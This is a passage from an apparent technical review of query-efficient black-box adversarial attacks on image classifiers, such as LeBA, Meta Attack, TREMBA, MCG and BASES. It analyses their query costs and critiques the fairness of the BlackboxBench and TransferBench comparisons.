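Spreading the training queries over the 2,000 test images would add 15 to each, so LeBA would use 23 queries per image, still fewer than SimBA++. But the estimate of 30,000 training queries is probably too low, because the few images that need thousands of queries add a great deal to a total and hardly affect a median. With the 155,400 queries from the original experiment on VGG-16, LeBA would use about 86 queries per image over the 2,000 images, and it would take about 7,064 images to bring that figure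 down to SimBA++'s.

GFCS had a median of 6 queries with no training at all. By this measure, no number of images would ever repay LeBA's training.

Using mean query counts could change that conclusion, and the formula strictly requires them because a mean multiplied by the number of images gives the total. Against Inception-v3, failed attacks add 140 queries to GFCS's mean and 55 to LeBA's. If the two means were otherwise equal, LeBA would use 85 fewer queries per image and offset the 302,300 training queries after about 3,600 images.

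### Fitting a substitute to the target

LeBA starts from a surrogate that already performs the target's task. An attacker can instead train a surrogate mainly to copy the target's replies, called a substitute model, and build transfer attacks on it. This approach uses nearly all its queries before the first attack, so the attack's success rate means little without the number of preparation queries.

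Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, did this without any real training images. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce 200,000 pictures for each dataset from prompts containing the class names. After training on these pictures, the substitute for a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 80.6% accuracy before they had sent any queries to the target. They then submitted some of the pictures to the target, once each, and continued training the substitute on the target's outputs.

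As the number of queries rose from 10,000 to 200,000, the success rate of untargeted transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 rose from 68.79% to 99.32%. The substitute's accuracy rose only from 84.22% to 87.8%, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how useful a substitute will be. The higher success rate probably requires class scores. In the paper's main comparisons, which allowed 150,000 queries, the same kind of attack succeeded on 98.68% of images when the target returned scores and on 70.79% when it returned only labels.

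The next table spreads preparation queries over the images attacked. Submitting each finished image adds one more query.

| Preparation queries | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

A 200,000-query substitute is inefficient for attacking only 100 images, because it uses 2,000 queries per image. *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Ma, Chen and Yong, 2020) reports that the surrogate-free attack Bandits averaged between 391 and 1,015 queries per success on four other CIFAR-10 classifiers under the same L∞ bound of 8/255. Using those means as the baseline, the substitute would match Bandits' query count somewhere between about 200 and 510 images, and for 10,000 images it would use far fewer queries. The estimate is rough because the targets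 differ.

An attacker could also stop at 10,000 preparation queries and search directly on the images where transfer fails. The other 190,000 queries raise the transfer success rate by 30.5 percentage points. If a search takes 500 queries per image, these extra queries reduce the total only when the attacker targets more than about 1,240 images. A fair baseline for a thoroughly fitted substitute is therefore a roughly fitted one followed by a search, as in Hybrid-Square.

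The last row of the table is realistic for model extraction, which aims to reproduce the target model. Shi and colleagues write that two recent extraction methods, SHAP and DualCOS, need millions of queries. An attacker who wants the copy for other reasons may treat the adversarial examples as a by-product, but one who wants only the adversarial examples would have to attack thousands of images to justify that many queries.

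Queries are the main obstacle for this kind of attacker, since the computation is modest. According to Shi and colleagues, the attack takes about 45 minutes on one GPU with 150,000 queries. The query count excludes the work of generating 200,000 pictures, and the attacker also has to know the target's class names. Fitting a substitute suits someone whose access to the target is cheap and hard to trace, or who has bought a copy of the model that they can query but not inspect.

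### Training on other models

Attackers can avoid preparation queries by training on their own models. In *Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict the target's gradient from an image, using the true gradients of three other classifiers on 10,000 images. On CIFAR-10, the attack measures 500 components of the target's gradient at every fifth step, using two queries for each, and corrects the network with them. In the other steps, it uses the network's predicted gradient and makes no queries to estimate it.

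The query counts include only queries to the target. On a VGG-19 trained on Tiny ImageNet, Meta Attack averaged 3,278 queries, compared with 8,904 for AutoZOOM, the next best. Training accounted for only part of this reduction. Across three datasets, the trained network needed about 30% fewer queries than an untrained one that learned only from the target's responses, and it succeeded more often.

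In one variant, Du and colleagues replaced the true gradients used in training with estimates obtained by querying four black-box models. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the trained network did almost as well, with 1,130 queries per attack instead of 1,103. If the estimates covered every pixel of 10,000 digits, training took about 63 million queries to the four models. The definition of preparation queries excludes these because none went to the target, but an attacker who rented the four models would still have had to pay for them.

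The Simulator Attack by Ma and colleagues takes this idea further by training on records of entire attacks. They ran Bandits against 14 CIFAR classifiers and stored its queries and the replies. On 30,000 such attacks of 200 queries each, they trained a network called the Simulator to predict how an unfamiliar classifier would reply. This took six million queries to the attacker's own models and 72 hours of training on one GPU. The real attack queries the target in the first ten rounds and in one round in five after that. In the other rounds, it queries the Simulator, which continues to be trained on the target's replies.

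Ma and colleagues also tested the same procedure with networks that had less training or none. The table gives their results on PyramidNet-272, a CIFAR-10 classifier, under an L2 bound. Every attack succeeded on every image.

| Attack | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits, no simulator | 151 | 110 |
| Untrained simulator | 105 | 52 |
| Simulator with ordinary training | 102 | 52 |
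| Simulator with full training | 92 | 52 |

Of the 59 queries saved per image, 46 came from using a network's predictions in place of some queries, even without training the network before the attack. The six million practice queries and the long training run saved the other 13. This training did not change the median, so its benefit was on the harder images. The most difficult image took 1,470 queries with the untrained network and 834 with the fully trained one. Without the untrained version in the table, a reader would naturally have credited all 59 saved queries to the training.

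Offline preparation also doesn't guarantee a good attack. Ma and colleagues trained Meta Attack on the same collection of networks, and it averaged 2,359 queries against PyramidNet-272, over 15 times as many as Bandits. They attribute this to the many queries it needs to measure gradients. Du and colleagues had found that Bandits needed more queries than Meta Attack on another CIFAR-10 classifier, but their tests allowed much smaller changes to the image. P-RGF, with one ready-made surrogate, averaged 64 queries against PyramidNet-272, fewer than the Simulator. The Simulator did better on the other three CIFAR-10 targets.

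Both methods require a collection of classifiers for the target's task or a similar one, so they suit an attacker who has plenty of models and computing time but can send the target few queries. The training doesn't have to match the target exactly. When Du and colleagues trained Meta Attack's network on CIFAR-10 and used it on Tiny ImageNet, the attack needed only 8% to 11% more queries than with a network trained for Tiny ImageNet.

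### A generator trained on surrogates

TREMBA, introduced in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (Huang and Zhang, 2019), also prepares without querying the target. It trains a generator that compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers and expands the list into a perturbation. Huang and Zhang trained the generator for 500 passes over 49,000 ImageNet images, until its perturbations fooled four surrogates. To attack a target, TREMBA searches over the numbers in this list instead of the pixels, so every perturbation it tries resembles ones that worked on the surrogates.

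In targeted attacks that had to make the classifier label an image as a tench, a kind of fish, TREMBA averaged 853 to 1,210 queries on four classifiers. P-RGF with the same surrogates and a transferred starting image averaged 2,262 to 10,048. If an attack failed on an image where the most successful attack succeeded, these averages count up to 50,000 queries for that image, so a low success rate can't improve them.

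TREMBA uses no preparation queries, so P is zero and it is ahead from the first image. It does need computation to train its generators, and the amount depends on the attacker's goal. One generator is enough for untargeted attacks, but targeted attacks need one for each target class. An attacker who always wants the same label can train once and attack any number of images and models. The targeted tests of ODS-RGF and Square Attack drew a random wrong class for each image, so TREMBA could need up to 1,000 generators for the same task on ImageNet. Huang and Zhang acknowledge this restriction and suggest that a single generator might eventually cover several classes.

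Offline training is most attractive when the target charges for each query. Huang and Zhang tested Google's commercial image-recognition service on ten images, with a limit of 500 queries each because of the price. TREMBA succeeded on nine, with a mean of 8 queries. The two best rivals each succeeded on seven, and the one that used fewer queries needed 114. Ten images are too few to compare success rates, but the difference in queries is large.

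Comparisons still tend to leave out such training. In their 100-query test, Song and colleagues compared their own method, ASA, with CG-Attack and others that learn from surrogates beforehand, and counted only queries to the target. ASA uses a language model to suggest plausible edits to a photograph, such as different weather, and an image editor to make them. It needs no training for the attack itself, but it depends on two large pretrained models, much as other attacks depend on downloaded surrogates. An edit that fools the target on one image can also work on others of the same class, so the queries spent finding it also help prepare attacks on those images. A per-image average would not show this.

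### Learning across a batch

Some attacks have no separate preparation phase because attacking each image helps with the next. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) combined transfer and search, as Hybrid-Square later did, but also used the labels that the target returns during a search to tune the local surrogates, which then produce better candidates for the remaining images. The queries that return these labels are part of the attack, so a total for the whole batch includes them.

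The attack also chooses which images to try first. The abstract of *Hybrid Batch Attacks* describes an attacker for whom each query is expensive, and who concentrates on the most promising images to find adversarial examples with "only a handful of queries". This is sensible for an attacker who needs a few successes and doesn't mind which images they come from, but an average query count over those images doesn't describe the whole image set.

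In a made-up batch of 100 images, half need 5 queries each and half need 1,000, for an average of 502.5. An attacker who needs any ten successes and can identify the easy images uses 50 queries in total, while one who picks ten images at random uses about 5,025. The first attacker's average of 5 covers only ten easy images, so comparing it with another attack's average over all 100 would be misleading. A matched comparison would give both attackers the same batch and required number of successes, and would let the baseline attacker choose images too.

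Learning across a batch requires many images and the freedom to attack them in any order, neither of which helps an attacker who has to alter one particular photograph.

### The persistent attacker

Real attackers, however, may stay with one target for a long time. Preparation then adds almost no queries per image, and a mean that excludes it describes the attack's eventual performance. Yang and colleagues similarly describe LeBA's potential for "life-long learning", meaning that it improves as it attacks more images. A defender who assumed that every attacker starts from scratch would underestimate one who has been sending queries for months.

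The strength of this reply depends on how long the target stays the same. At 50 images a day, an attacker would need about 146 days to reach LeBA's break-even point of 7,300 images on Inception-v3. If the owner replaced the model every three months, the attacker would attack only about 4,500 images before each replacement. The trained surrogate might remain useful against the new model, but the LeBA experiments tested each surrogate only on the target it had learned from.

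Ma and colleagues raise two further objections to training a substitute model by querying the target. The attacker has to repeat the resource-intensive training for each new target, and the many queries make the attack easier to defend against. Offline methods such as theirs avoid the first problem and reduce the second, since the attacker can finish training before querying the target.

A persistent attacker also has little reason to spend queries on preparation before the attack. LeBA needed fewer queries than SimBA++ on its first 1,000 images, while it was still learning, so the attacker can start on the target images immediately. The useful result for this attacker is the running average of queries per image, plotted against the number of images attacked. The same curve would show an attacker with only 50 images how little LeBA had learned by then.

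## BlackboxBench: many attacks in one code base

Most of the comparisons so far come from papers that propose an attack and test it against a few others. Zheng and colleagues ran 29 attacks that query the target and 30 transfer attacks in a single code base, BlackboxBench, which they first posted in 2023 and published in a journal version in 2025. Among the score-based attacks, those with surrogates did much better than the rest, and MCG did best. All the attacks were tested with the same images, bounds and query limits, but the surrogates may have differed, which makes the ranking of the top attacks hard to interpret.

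### A pipeline of four blocks

The benchmark consists of 14,950 evaluations, each of one attack against one target model on one dataset, with one goal and one norm. Transfer attacks account for 13,332 of them, because Zheng and colleagues tested these attacks on many pairs of surrogate and target models. Score-based attacks account for 988 and label-only attacks for 630.

BlackboxBench ran the query-based attacks on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one from each class. It attacked six models for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, and five of these 14 were adversarially trained. The attacks were both targeted and untargeted, with L∞ and L2 bounds. In targeted attacks, the intended class was the one in the middle of the target model's ranking of classes for that image.

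All the query-based attacks follow the same pipeline of four blocks:

1. *Initialization.* Choose a starting image. A score-based attack starts from an image that the target still classifies correctly, and a label-only attack from one that the target already gets wrong.
2. *Query.* Send the current image to the target and read the reply.
3. *Perturbation generation.* Use the reply to work out the next change to the image.
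4. *Acceptance check.* Decide whether to keep the change, then return to the second block until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

Score-based attacks differ mainly in the third block, where Square Attack draws a random square and P-RGF uses its surrogate to help estimate a gradient. Both use the same code to load images and run the loop, which prevents some of the accidental differences that Lord and colleagues found in earlier evaluations. But the surrogate, the step length and other inputs to the blocks can still differ.

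### Four of the five surrogate attacks lead

Of the 16 score-based attacks, five use surrogates: MCG, P-RGF, BASES, CG-Attack and Subspace Attack. Zheng and colleagues plot success rate against mean number of queries for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and publish the full tables on an online leaderboard. They rank MCG first for targeted and untargeted attacks and call P-RGF's performance "remarkably comparable". Square Attack did best among the random-search methods, and SignHunter did best among those that estimate gradients without a surrogate.

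In untargeted L∞ attacks on ResNet-50, the success rates of MCG, P-RGF, BASES and CG-Attack rose fastest as the number of queries grew. Subspace Attack was not in this group.

Another experiment varied the L∞ bound from 1/255 to 32/255. At the largest bound, NES succeeded on 79% of images and every other attack on 100%, so only query counts could distinguish the other attacks. At the smallest, no attack exceeded 31%. Square Attack matched MCG, the best of the four leaders, at that rate, and the surrogate-free Parsimonious Attack reached 27%. The four leaders' advantage in success rate therefore appears only at intermediate bounds, although Zheng and colleagues write that these attacks do better "across any attack budget".

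The benchmark also makes the progress look more recent than it was. Zheng and colleagues say that attacks combining surrogates with queries emerged in 2022 and finally improved success rates and query counts together. But they cite P-RGF and CG-Attack by their 2022 publications, and the two attacks first appeared in 2019 and 2020, respectively. Subspace Attack also dates from 2019. If the journal version of P-RGF performs much like the original, an attack from 2019 nearly matches the best one from 2023.

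### How MCG finds its starting image

MCG stands for "meta conditional generator". Yin, Zhang and colleagues (*Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, 2023) designed it as an addition to existing attacks. It supplies a promising first perturbation, or a distribution to draw perturbations from, and an ordinary query-based attack continues from there.

The generator is a network that turns an image and some random numbers into a perturbation for that image. Yin and colleagues train it by meta-learning, which prepares a network to adapt to a new task in a few steps. Each image counts as a task. All of this training happens on a surrogate, before the attacker sends the target anything:

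1. Build a large set of adversarial perturbations on the surrogate, and train the generator to produce similar ones.
2. Take 16 images. For each, copy the generator and adjust the copy in four steps, so that its perturbations fool the surrogate on that image.
3. Move the original generator a small distance towards the average of the 16 copies. If φ stands for its weights and φᵢ for those of copy i, the update is φ ← φ + β · (1/16) · Σ(φᵢ − φ), with β = 0.0006.
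4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new images.

This should leave the generator at a point from which a few steps are enough for most images. The attack on a new image then runs as follows:

1. Adjust the last layers of the surrogate to match the target's replies to earlier images, their altered versions and the new, unaltered image.
2. Adjust the generator to the new image, using the updated surrogate.
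3. Draw a perturbation and pass it to the query-based attack as its starting point.
4. Record the target's replies for use on later images.

Like LeBA, MCG therefore learns from the target as the attacker works through a set of images.

The offline training assumes access to a lot of data. In the main experiments, the surrogate and target models were trained on the same training set. Meta-training used that entire set for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, it used the training images of ten classes, and the test images came from the same ten classes. BlackboxBench draws one image from each of 1,000 classes, so a generator trained in the original way would be tested on 990 classes that its meta-training didn't cover.

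The table shows how much MCG helped Square Attack in untargeted attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. Every attack succeeded.

| Target | Square Attack, mean queries | MCG + Square Attack, mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-PreAct-110 | 227.3 | 39.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 260.3 | 47.6 |
| VGG-19 | 342.0 | 57.9 |
| PyramidNet-110 | 165.5 | 29.6 |

MCG cut queries by 82% to 83% on every target. The median fell to 1, so the first perturbation fooled the target on at least half of the images. That median apparently leaves out one query per image, since the attacker needs the target's output on the unaltered image before generating a perturbation. Counting that query would raise the median to 2 but hardly change the means.

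A plain transfer attack followed by Square Attack might save as many queries without meta-learning. If the transfer attack fooled 83% of images on ResNet-PreAct-110 at the first try and Square Attack needed its usual 227 queries on the rest, the mean would be about 40, the same as with MCG. The informative baseline is again Hybrid-Square, this time with ResNet-18 as its surrogate.

MCG's performance also depends on the attack it assists. On the same target, it averaged 124.1 queries with NES and 199.3 with SimBA. SignHunter alone, with no surrogate, averaged 167.0, fewer than MCG with SimBA. The benefit was also smaller in targeted attacks. On ResNet-PreAct-110, MCG reduced the mean for NES by 24%, from 774 to 592 queries, compared with 56% in the untargeted attack.

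### An audit of the comparison

BlackboxBench's paper and supplement make it possible to check the conditions one at a time. The table covers the 16 score-based attacks.

| Condition | What the attacks had | Matched? |
|---|---|---|
| Images | The same 1,000 from ImageNet and 10,000 from CIFAR-10 | Yes |
| Bound | L∞ of 0.03; L2 of 3 on ImageNet and 1 on CIFAR-10 | Yes |
| Targets and feedback | The same models, with scores for every class | Yes |
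| Query limit | 10,000 untargeted, 100,000 targeted | Yes |
| Surrogates | None for 11 attacks, unspecified for the other five | No |
| Settings | From the original papers where possible | Same rule, unequal effect |
| Preparation | Extensive for some attacks, none for others | Not counted |
| Failures | Left out of mean and median queries | Same rule, can favour attacks that fail |

Matching conditions across so many attacks is an achievement, but the conditions differ from those in earlier comparisons. The L2 bound of 3 is about a quarter of the 12.3 that Lord and colleagues allowed on 224×224 images, so the two rankings could disagree even if both were fair.

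Zheng and colleagues chose ImageNet images at random without first checking that the target classified them correctly, which affects the absolute numbers more than the ranking. ResNet-50 is 76% accurate, so it probably misclassifies about 240 of the 1,000 images before any attack. The success rates exclude these images, but one plot of queries per image includes them at zero queries. If the published mean query counts also included them, the means would be too low, and by different amounts for different targets.

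#### Which surrogates?

The supplement includes a long table of settings for the score-based attacks. The table leaves the entries for MCG's surrogate and generator blank and omits P-RGF, BASES and Subspace Attack. For CG-Attack, it describes the generator but lists no surrogate.

As a general rule, Zheng and colleagues adopted each original paper's settings whenever possible. If they did the same for surrogates, P-RGF had one, BASES had up to 20, and Subspace Attack had three, trained on a small, separate training set. That might explain why Subspace Attack fell behind the other four.

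Results for CG-Attack suggest how much such differences can matter. Feng and colleagues used three surrogates for each of four CIFAR-10 targets and reported a mean of 53 queries per success across the targets. The MCG paper used ResNet-18 as the surrogate and reported a mean of 233 for CG-Attack across four targets of the same kinds. Other details of the two experiments may differ, but this fourfold gap for one attack is far larger than the gap Zheng and colleagues describe between MCG and P-RGF.

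MCG's original surrogate for ImageNet raises a more serious problem, because it was ResNet-50, the model that Zheng and colleagues attack in their main overview. Yin and colleagues report an error rate of 23.97% for their ResNet-50, and the benchmark's version has 23.87%, so the two may well be the same downloaded model. If they are, and the benchmark kept this surrogate, MCG won with a copy of the target. MCG fooled the target on only 31% of images at a bound of 1/255, which is some evidence against this, because an attacker with a copy of an ordinary ImageNet classifier can usually fool it on most images at that bound. But MCG samples from a generator instead of following the gradient directly, so it might not take full advantage of a copy.

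The settings also do not specify which query-based attack MCG assisted, although this choice made a large difference in the original CIFAR-10 experiment.

#### Settings and preparation

Where an original paper gave no suitable settings, Zheng and colleagues looked for reasonable values and then kept them fixed for both norms and both goals. They argue that consistent settings make the evaluation fair. The settings table has entries for 13 score-based attacks, and in only one of them, BABIES, do the values clearly adapt to the goal and dataset. (SignHunter has one different value in its last column, which looks like a slip.)

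Keeping settings consistent can put an attack at a disadvantage, as the short default step did to SimBA-ODS in the 2022 re-run. BlackboxBench uses a step of 2.55 for NES throughout, apparently on a scale from 0 to 255. On that scale, the L∞ bound is 7.65, which NES could reach in three steps. The ImageNet L2 bound is 765. If the step is measured in the L2 norm there, NES would need 300 steps to reach the bound, which takes at least 4,500 of its 10,000 queries at 15 directions per step. Choices like this one may partly explain why some older attacks did poorly.

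The benchmark's mean query count includes only queries to the target during successful attacks. MCG and CG-Attack train their generators on surrogates, so training adds no queries to the target, but the benchmark doesn't measure the computation it takes. Some attacks without surrogates also need preparation, such as AdvFlow, which relies on a pretrained network to propose perturbations.

MCG's learning from earlier images is harder to account for. The settings table shows its fine-tuning options switched on, so its results probably depend on how many images came before. It had up to 10,000 images to learn from on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. P-RGF starts afresh on each image and might do better than MCG on the first few.

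### The value of a surrogate and the skill of an attack

Under these conditions, the benchmark gives good evidence that surrogates save many queries when they share the target's training data. Four attacks that use their surrogates in quite different ways all beat the best surrogate-free attacks at the main bound, and their lead is consistent with the savings that other papers report. Poorly chosen settings for Square Attack are unlikely to explain all of these results.

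The order among the four is much less informative. MCG might have come first because it uses a surrogate well, because it had a better one, or because it learned from earlier images. Separating these explanations would require giving every attack the same surrogates and running MCG without its learning across images.

The comparison should also include Hybrid-Square with those surrogates. The four-block design makes this easy because a transfer attack could supply the starting image in the first block. Zheng and colleagues tested 98 pairs of transfer attacks but left out combinations of query-based attacks, arguing that research on query-based attacks concentrates on search strategies.

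Giving some transfer attacks more surrogates than others can affect their ranking, even when the paper lists every surrogate. In BlackboxBench, most transfer attacks had only ResNet-50 as a surrogate, while those that fuse several models had five. The reported success rates are averages over 17 ImageNet targets, which include all five surrogates. Attacks with five surrogates therefore had full access to five of their targets, while the others had full access to one.

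The best pair combined SIA, which transforms different parts of the image in different ways, with an ensemble of the five models. It averaged 78.5%, compared with 75.1% for all pairs that included SIA. If it fooled its five surrogates, which are also targets, on every image, its success rate on the other 12 targets would be only about 70%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that SIA's images suit separately trained models better than variants of a single model. The overlap between surrogates and targets is a simpler explanation, which could be tested by averaging every attack's results over only those 12 targets.

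According to *TransferBench*, a later benchmark, evaluations of ensemble attacks had generally failed to consider how the choice of surrogates affects transfer.

### New images and newer targets

To check whether the ranking of attacks depended on the images, Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet validation images, again one per class. The ranking stayed consistent and the averages varied little, although results for individual images within a class varied widely.

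The supplement explains why the averages are so steady. If the result for one image lies between 0 and N, the standard deviation of the average over C images is at most

√(N² / 4C)

For a success rate on 1,000 images, this is 1.6 percentage points. For mean queries with a limit of 10,000, it is 158, and the observed variation should be well below that. A thousand images are therefore enough to separate attacks whose means differ by several hundred queries, but not necessarily two attacks near the top of the ranking whose means differ by ten. The experiment also changed only the images, so a ranking that depended on unequal surrogates would look just as stable.

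The choice of target model made more difference. Zheng and colleagues compared five ImageNet classifiers in untargeted L∞ attacks. Two newer models, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, were harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 with most methods. (The supplement lists the larger ConvNeXt-S instead of ConvNeXt-T.) The older Inception-v3 was about as hard as the two newer models for some attacks.

BlackboxBench measures difficulty by dividing the mean number of queries per success by the success rate. This raises the figure when attacks fail, but not by enough. If an attack succeeds on half of the images with a mean of 1,000 queries, the ratio is 2,000. Counting the full 10,000 queries for each failure gives 11,000 queries per success. So the newer models may be even harder to attack than the published ratios suggest.

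Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to smoother decision boundaries, which they illustrate by plotting each model's predictions on a plane through three random images. The explanation is plausible, but three images can't establish a general pattern. For attacks that use surrogates, a poor match between surrogate and target could also contribute, though it can't be the whole explanation because surrogate-free attacks struggled with the newer models too. The main overview covers only ResNet-50, the target against which surrogates may be most useful.

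Surrogates should also help less against defended models, because Zheng and colleagues found extremely low transfer between ordinary models and adversarially trained ones. Even so, MCG had the highest success rate and used the fewest queries in targeted attacks on defended ImageNet models. Its success rate was only 10% to 15% lower than on the undefended ResNet-50. Either its surrogate matched these targets better than an ordinary model would, or much of its success came from the search that follows the first perturbation.

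The benchmark's analysis of transfer assumes shared training data. It compared 12 architectures from four families in all 144 pairings. Attacks transferred well within each family, but across families, similarity of design predicted transfer poorly. For example, ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer, were highly vulnerable to each other's adversarial examples. The similarity between two models' adversarial perturbations was a better predictor. Reporting this similarity for each surrogate would make the score-based results easier to compare, but the study did not test whether it predicts transfer when the training data differ.

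### The leaderboard since the journal version

Zheng and colleagues promise to keep updating the BlackboxBench website. In December 2025, it listed the same 16 score-based, 13 label-only and 30 transfer attacks as the paper. The benchmark had grown considerably before then. An earlier description by Zheng and colleagues lists 15 query-based attacks. None of them uses a surrogate, so the current leaders, which all do, were added later.

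The documentation for the public code was less up to date than the website. In November 2025, Zheng and colleagues still listed only seven score-based attacks in the documentation, omitting MCG, P-RGF, BASES, CG-Attack and Subspace Attack. The listed attacks and published settings alone were not enough to repeat the comparison between the top attacks on the leaderboard.

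## TransferBench: do the queries help once the surrogates are fixed?

BlackboxBench kept the images, bounds and query limits equal but left the surrogates of its best attacks unspecified. *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) gave every attack the same surrogates. The attacks it tested build an image on several surrogates at once, send it to the target and use the reply to improve the next image. They did no better than a baseline that treats all surrogates alike and uses the replies only to check whether the attack has succeeded.

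### An inner attack and an outer search

*TransferBench* describes the attacks as two nested problems. In the inner problem, the attacker holds a pool of surrogates and a list of settings w, usually one weight per surrogate, and looks for the image that does best against the weighted pool. In the outer problem, the attacker sends that image to the target and uses the reply to choose a better w.

BASES, which Cai, Song and colleagues proposed in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, is a clear example. Let Lᵢ be the loss of surrogate i and L the target's loss, all rising as the attack gets closer to success. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The inner problem is to find

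δ(w) = the allowed δ that maximises Σ wᵢ · Lᵢ(x + δ)

and the outer problem is to choose the w that maximises L(x + δ(w)). With 20 surrogates, the outer search covers 20 numbers, whereas a search over pixels would cover 150,528. In the paper's main experiments, it runs as follows:

1. Give each of the 20 surrogates a weight of 0.05. Take ten gradient steps on the weighted loss and send the resulting image to the target.
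2. If the attack has not succeeded, pick one surrogate. Make two copies of the weights, one with that surrogate's weight raised by 0.005 and one with it lowered by 0.005, and rescale each copy to add up to 1.
3. For each copy, take ten more gradient steps on the surrogates and send the result to the target.
4. Keep the weights and the perturbation that got the better reply, and return to step 2 with another surrogate.

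### Thirty times fewer queries

Cai and colleagues say that BASES needs at least 30 times fewer queries than the best earlier methods. They tested it on 1,000 images from a 2017 competition, which assigns a wrong target class to each image, with an L∞ bound of 16/255. The earlier methods could use up to 500 queries per image, while BASES stopped at 50. The table shows the mean number of queries per success in targeted attacks, with the success rate in brackets.

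| Attack | Surrogates | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASES | 20 | 3.0 (95.9%) | 1.8 (99.4%) | 1.8 (99.7%) |
| GFCS | 20 | 101 (89.1%) | 76 (95.2%) | 86 (92.9%) |
| TREMBA | 4 | 92 (89.2%) | 70 (90.5%) | 100 (85.1%) |
| Transfer, then Square Attack | 20 | 34.1 (64.7%) | 24.5 (83.8%) | 24.7 (84.3%) |

The figure of 30 is the ratio in the closest of the comparisons with GFCS and TREMBA, 92 queries to 3.0 for BASES on VGG-19. It applies only to targeted attacks. In untargeted attacks, TREMBA averaged between 2.4 and 7.5 queries and BASES averaged 1.2, so the ratio was between about 2 and 6.

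TREMBA had only four surrogates because Cai and colleagues judged retraining its generators with more to be too resource-intensive. GFCS had all 20 and still needed 34 to 48 times as many queries as BASES, so unequal surrogate pools can't explain the whole gap.

Much of the difference between BASES and GFCS probably comes from what they do between queries. Before each query, BASES takes ten gradient steps on 20 surrogates, computing 200 surrogate gradients, while GFCS usually computes one. BASES has run a full transfer attack by the time it sends its first image, whereas GFCS starts from the unaltered photograph. A BASES query took 18 seconds on one GPU with 20 surrogates and 2.4 seconds with four. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) identifies this kind of computational burden as the main practical limit on attacks that use several surrogates at once.

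In the last row of the table, a surrogate-free search gets the same head start, much as in Hybrid-Square. On DenseNet-121, the equally weighted image fooled the target 75.5% of the time, and Square Attack succeeded on 33.9% of the remaining images within 500 queries. BASES succeeded on nearly all of them. Cai and colleagues conclude that searching over a few weights is more efficient than searching over pixels.

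The comparison also doesn't control for how long each method attacked the surrogates. Square Attack took over after ten gradient steps on the surrogates, while BASES kept attacking them throughout. Ten steps is very few for a targeted transfer attack, which Suya and colleagues found can keep improving well past 40. BASES might have solved the remaining images because it adjusted the weights, or because it gave the surrogate attack more steps.

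### How far do the weights move?

The settings of BASES allow a rough check. Fifty queries allow about 25 rounds, so an attack that takes the surrogates in turn changes each weight once or twice. Each weight starts at 0.05 and moves by 0.005 at a time, so it ends between about 0.04 and 0.06. If each round continues from the last perturbation, as the pseudocode suggests, the image also receives about 250 more gradient steps. On VGG-19, the success rate rose from 54% at the first query to 96% at the fiftieth, while the weights barely changed.

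A rise like this doesn't require the attacker to learn anything from the replies. If every attempt had an independent 54% chance of success, four attempts would succeed on

1 − 0.46⁴ ≈ 95.5%

of images. Successive attempts on one image are not independent, since some images are harder than others, so fixed weights would do worse than this. But an attacker who keeps trying and checks each time will always look better than one who tries once.

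Several other results in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* also suggest that the weights matter little:

- Cai and colleagues tried weight changes from 0.001 to 0.02 per round. Success was similar throughout this twentyfold range.
- They replaced the search with the exact gradient of the target's loss with respect to the weights, which a real attacker would not have. The results were about the same. They take this as evidence that the search works as well as an exact gradient, but it is also what one would expect if neither had much to gain.
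- In untargeted attacks on three classifiers for TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, BASES averaged 1.0 queries with a success rate of 100%. It needed between 811 and 1,445 times fewer queries than the Simulator Attack. Since the first image nearly always worked, the weight search contributed almost nothing to these ratios.

In the most telling experiment, Cai and colleagues ran targeted BASES attacks on VGG-19 for a fixed number of rounds and stored every image sent. They then sent these images in the same order to each of six other classifiers, stopping when an image fooled the classifier. These classifiers returned only labels, which did not influence the images. The stored images fooled five of the six on almost all of the 100 photographs. On the sixth, the transformer ViT-L/16, the success rate rose from 18% with the first image to 63% with the whole sequence.

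This result shows that BASES can succeed on most targets without adapting to them. It does not show that any sequence would have worked, because VGG-19's responses had guided this one. Cai and colleagues present the result as an advantage because it extends BASES to targets that return only labels, but it also weakens the case for adapting the weights to each target.

A more direct test would keep the surrogates, the number of steps and the number of images sent the same, but fix the weights at 0.05. One *TransferBench* baseline is based on this idea.

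### Equal pools and two plain baselines

Brau and colleagues compare eight published attacks whose original experiments used very different numbers of surrogates. The experiments for Subspace Attack, Hybrid Batch Attacks and a later method called DSA each used three. Those for SimBA-ODS, GFCS and GAA each used four, while DSWEA's used ten and BASES's used 20.

BASES itself did much better with larger surrogate pools. It fooled DenseNet-121 on all 100 images with 20 surrogates and on 98% with ten, but with four, all three targets were much harder to fool. The larger pools also included closer relatives of the targets, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of surrogates from that of their resemblance to the target. The first four surrogates were VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet, none of them a DenseNet. The next six included DenseNet-161 and ResNeXt-101, which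 gave each of the three targets a near relative in the pool of ten.

*TransferBench* fixes the surrogate pool in each of three scenarios. The surrogates resemble the target in the homogeneous scenario and come from other architecture families in the heterogeneous one. The third scenario combines the homogeneous setup with robust targets, which are classifiers hardened against adversarial examples. The query budget is the same in all three. The benchmark has 11 targets, eight of them for ImageNet, and reports success rates and the mean number of queries per success.

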